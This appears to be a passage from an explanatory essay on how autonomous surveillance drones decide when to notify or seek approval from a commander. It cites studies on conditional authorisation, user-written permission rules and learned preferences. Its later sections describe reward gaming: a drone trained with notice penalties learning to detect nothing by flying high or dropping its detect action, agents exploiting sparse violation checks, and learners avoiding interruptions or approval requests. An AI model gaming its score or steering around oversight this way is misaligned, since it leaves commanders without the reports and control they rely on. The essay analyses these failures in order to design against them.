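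A rule changed by hand also stays changed until somebody changes it back. If the commander relaxes reporting for market day and forgets to restore the original rule, the relaxed one still applies that night. Manual changes should therefore expire automatically.

### Switching on a written condition

A written condition takes effect without the commander's attention. Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems*, propose that rescue drones ask for permission when their vision becomes unreliable. In their example, a drone searching a river in snow detects a possible victim with a score of 0.43. The threshold is 0.4, so on the score alone the drone would start tracking. But its training pictures included too little snow for the score to be trustworthy. The proposed rules are:

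- If the score reaches the threshold and the vision is reliable, the drone starts tracking and notifies the operator.
- If the score reaches the threshold but the vision is unreliable, the drone sends a high-priority alert and asks for permission to track.
- If the score falls between a lower alert threshold and the main one, the drone sends a low-priority alert and continues its current task.

The condition turns a notification duty into an authorisation requirement. The software estimates reliability by repeating the detection with random parts of the model switched off and measuring how much the answers vary, and by comparing current conditions with those in the training pictures. Either test can trigger the authorisation requirement. A buffer around the limits keeps small fluctuations from changing the rule back and forth.

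Abraham and colleagues had not yet built the whole system or tested the thresholds. In their design, if several drones raise alerts at once and the operator can't handle them all, the drones left waiting make their own decisions until the operator is free. The rule is sensible in a river rescue, where a drone that tracks a log does little harm, but at the compound it would suspend the authorisation requirement during an attack.

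A condition can also refer to the operator's state, and Haije lists workload and stress among the facts that might change a rule. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) describes estimating an operator's mental workload from physiological and behavioural data, with a surveillance simulator as a test case, and adapting the system's assistance to it. A drone could use such an estimate to group minor notices while the commander deals with an emergency, or to send requests to a second operator. It should not use the estimate to skip approvals, because an intruder could then remove the requirement by keeping the commander busy.

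### Rules that users write for themselves

The people who must live with these conditions seem the obvious choice to write them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach that went beyond the tasks, such as reading the user's private messages.

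One group approved or refused every action. In another group, a language model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The last group set rules beforehand by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approved each action | Model filtered actions | Wrote own rules |
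|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Share of overreach requests approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action, after adjustment. That difference remained statistically significant when Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the smaller difference from the filtered group did not. Writing rules reduced the number of requests, but the 13 seconds saved could be due to chance.

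The rules had little effect because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which postponed the decision until the assistant was about to act. They then usually said yes. Participants had manually approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for private information, even though that rule would have blocked only overreaching actions.

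The approval rate might be high partly because people who chose "never" for a category received no requests in it. But this cannot explain why the group blocked less overreach overall, because that total includes everything the "never" rules stopped.

Overreach in this experiment was not always harmful. All 31 rule-writers asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm a flight did so, and many people would welcome such a call. Excluding that request, the rule-writers still approved 61 per cent of overreach requests, compared with 32 per cent in the group that approved each action. The rule-writers were the only group to approve most overreach requests, and the share across all three groups was just under half. The day was simulated, so a bad approval had no real consequences. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, but the original sample shows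 the same pattern.

A commander who sets every rule to "ask" has likewise decided very little. Yan suggests that before the user chooses an "ask" rule, the interface should estimate how many requests it will produce. At the compound, the software could replay last month's patrols and count the requests the rule would have produced.

### Haije's pilot

The remaining approach is to let the drone learn which rules the commander wants in which situation. Haije tried this with three participants, who were students and an intern at TNO. Each played a soldier teaching a drone to fly to a marked spot, look around and return. The priorities, in order, were the drone's survival, completing the mission and avoiding discovery.

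Seven facts described each scenario: day or night, city or mountains, clear weather or fog, and whether there were reports of enemy radars, enemy tanks, hostiles in the village, or a friendly VIP about to arrive. Each fact had two possible values, so there were 2⁷ = 128 scenarios. For every scenario, each participant set the drone's notification frequency (low or high), its speed (slow or fast), a time limit (short, long or none), whether it could fly over the village and over the lake, and how far it had to stay from any tanks and radars.

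The participants wanted different things:

- Participant 1 wanted slow, careful flight at night and in fog, and a wide berth around tanks and radars.
- Participant 2 cared more about terrain, and wanted slower flight and more frequent notices in the mountains. This participant never allowed flights over the village, where the noise would annoy people, and always allowed them over the lake, which looked like a small stream.
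- Participant 3 wanted more notices when a VIP was due or when several dangers coincided. The drone could pass close to a tank in fog, because a tank crew relies on sight.

Haije then trained separate models for each participant and each constraint on 96 of the scenarios, and tested them on the other 32. One kind, k-nearest neighbours, copies the answers from the most similar stored scenarios. The other, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees.

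The results are F1 scores, which combine two shares. Suppose a participant chose "high" in ten test scenarios, and the model predicts "high" in 12, nine of them correctly. Its precision *P* is 9/12 = 0.75, and its recall *R*, the share of the participant's "high" choices that it found, is 9/10 = 0.9. Then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) ≈ 0.82

A perfect model scores 1. Averaged over all participants and constraints, k-nearest neighbours and XGBoost both scored about 0.95 when they had the seven facts. Without those facts, k-nearest neighbours averaged 0.60 and XGBoost averaged 0.54. Most models improved little after about 50 scenarios.

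For notification frequency, the only interaction constraint in the pilot, context made less difference.

| Participant | F1 without context | F1 with context (XGBoost) | F1 with context (k-nearest neighbours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

A model without context can only give the same answer every time. If that answer is right in a share *s* of the scenarios, its precision is *s* and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2*s* / (1 + *s*). An F1 of 0.92 therefore means that participant 2 chose the same notification frequency in about 27 of the 32 test scenarios, and 0.88 means that participant 1 did so in about 25. A fixed rule would have worked fairly well for both. However, a constant guess gets a high F1 whenever one answer is common. On a measure without this bias, where chance scores 0.5, the models with context scored between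 0.88 and 1.00 for notification frequency. This suggests they had learned how the choices varied with context, though that mattered mostly for participant 3.

Models trained on all three participants together averaged only 0.78 with XGBoost and 0.72 with k-nearest neighbours. A compound with several commanders would therefore need a separate model for each, and the drone's reporting would change at every shift handover. People usually expect a colleague to adapt in this way, but an incoming commander should be told which settings have changed.

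Three participants are far too few to show how well this works for people in general. They never saw the drone fly under their constraints, so when they rated their control over it at 9 out of 10, they may have been rating a drone that did exactly what they imagined. Each test scenario was another combination of the same seven facts, supplied without error. A real drone would have to work out for itself whether there was fog, and would meet situations that the seven facts don't describe.

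None of the options included an authorisation requirement, so the pilot provides no evidence on whether a drone can learn when to ask for approval. Learning this from approvals could be risky. In Yan's experiment, software that learned from the rule-writers' answers would have learned to permit two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. In 56 cases, participants were asked about an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

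### Relying on the perception that the rule should check

If the drone decides whether a rule applies, it relies on the same perception that the rule is meant to check. Suppose the commander wants video of every patrol in fog, because the detector misses more people then. If the drone mistakes fog for clear weather, it stops sending video while the detector is missing more people. Abraham and colleagues warn that vision models can be wrong with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions, so a high score does not rule out this mistake. Their own rules require a detection before the drone requests help. If snow hides the victim completely, the score stays low and the drone never requests help, even if it rates its own vision as unreliable.

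The objection is weaker when the condition doesn't depend on the camera. A clock can show that it is night, a weather service can report fog, and the commander can enter an intelligence report. Unstable classification can also be a reason to alert someone. Abraham and colleagues describe the crash in March 2018 in which an Uber test car killed a woman. The software had detected her six seconds earlier and classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, but it was not designed to alert the person in the driver's seat. A rule that triggered an alert whenever the classification kept changing might have given that person a few seconds to brake.

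Neither remedy covers an error that is both confident and steady. The best reply is to let learning add requests and notices without letting it remove a fixed minimum. If *M* is the set of situations in which the written rules require the drone to involve the commander, and *L* is the set in which the learned model recommends it, the drone must do so in

*M* ∪ *L*

that is, in any situation that belongs to at least one of the sets. A mistake in *L* can then waste the commander's time but cannot cancel a required request.

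This protection is only as good as *M*. A minimum that requires reporting every armed person still fails when the detector misses one. A minimum tied to the drone's own actions is more robust, because the drone can tell without a camera that it is about to call the guards. For notices, the minimum could include a picture of each fence every ten minutes, whatever the detector has found.

The minimum must also be small. If it includes every person, learning cannot help the commander at the marketplace. If the model can only add requests, their number will tend to grow, so the commander should be able to delete learned additions at any time. The drone could also suggest removing part of the minimum, for example after the commander has dismissed 40 notices about the baker's van. A person should decide on each suggestion, keeping in mind that an intruder could make a van seem routine by driving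 it past the gate every morning for 40 days.

### When each notice costs points

In reinforcement learning, a drone learns from a score instead of from the commander's choices. This favours whatever behaviour earns the most points, including behaviour that nobody wanted. Haije cites a Tetris program that paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing, and a game-playing agent that killed itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2.

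Suppose the drone's designers want to prevent another flood of notices and deduct *c* points for each one. The drone earns *V* points for reporting an armed person, who is present on a share *p* of patrols, and an ordinary patrol produces *n* notices. A drone that looks for people then scores, on average,

*pV* − *cn*

more than one that doesn't look at all. If *V* is 100, *p* is 1 in 100, *n* is 5 and *c* is 1, the difference is 1 − 5 = −4, so training favours the drone that detects nothing. That drone complies with its notification duty, which only begins with a detection. It could avoid detections by flying too high or keeping away from the marketplace. Haije's drone could simply leave out *detect*, which is one of the actions it chooses.

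Raising *V* to 1,000 makes looking worth 5 points more than not looking, but this no longer holds when the drone reaches a marketplace with 200 people. Awarding points for every notice encourages false alarms. The designers could deduct points for misses, but this only works in training, where they know who is armed. It is safer to leave the number of notices out of the score and limit notices with a grouping rule. The detector should also run all the time, so that the drone cannot gain by switching it off.

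The same choice arises with authorisation. The designers can make an unapproved action expensive or forbid it:

- with a penalty, the drone maximises its expected score minus λ for each expected violation;
- with a hard constraint, it maximises its expected score over only those plans that contain no violation.

If leaving the permitted area without approval gains 30 points and the penalty λ is 20, the drone leaves. Raising λ to 1,000 stops it only if the training program detects enough violations. If it detects one in 50, the average penalty is still 20 and the drone still leaves. Under a hard constraint, no gain would make the drone leave, but it may have no permitted plan left when two rules conflict. Penalties are better for preferences, such as a quieter route, where the commander would accept an exception for a good enough reason.

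Some training methods that designers call "constrained" limit only the average number of violations, so a limit of 0.01 per patrol still allows one violation every 100 patrols. Blocking every violation requires a runtime monitor. Even if a hard constraint requires the drone to report every detection, the drone can comply by not looking for anything.

If a monitor or commander overrides a drone that is still learning, the overrides can affect what it learns. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong studied how to design agents that neither seek nor avoid interruptions, a property that *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) calls safe interruptibility. In Orseau and Armstrong's model, an interruption replaces the agent's chosen action with another, such as flying home. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines an agent as safely interruptible if interruptions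 do not prevent it from learning to act nearly as well as possible for a setting without interruptions.

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Suppose that from the north fence the drone's best next step is worth 10 points, but the commander sends it home nine times in ten, which is worth 2. The south fence is worth 5. A method called Sarsa values a place by what the drone actually does next, so it values the north fence at

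0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8

and the drone learns to avoid it. Q-learning values a place by the best available next step, whatever the drone did, so the north fence stays at 10. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions. Sarsa and another common family, policy-gradient methods, are not, although a simple modification can sometimes make them so.

One condition is that some interruptions must fail to take effect during learning, or the drone would never discover what it could have done at the north fence. The chance that they take effect rises towards certainty over time. A real drone should never ignore its commander, so designers should do this training in a simulator. The guarantee also applies to the eventual result of learning, so it gives little assurance about a drone in its first month.

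The result does not cover an authorisation requirement that makes the drone hover while it waits. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that Orseau and Armstrong's solution overrides the agent's action instead of holding the agent in place. If waiting takes time the drone could have used to earn points, even a drone trained with Q-learning will favour plans that need no approval. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that switching off learning during an interruption doesn't solve this if the interruption also ends the agent's chance to earn more points.

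The designers could leave out the time the drone spends waiting for an answer when they score it, so that it loses nothing by asking. This would only remove a reason not to ask, whereas the off-switch game gives an agent a reason to ask. The drone would then have no reason to spare the commander's time, so a written rule would have to limit how often it asks.
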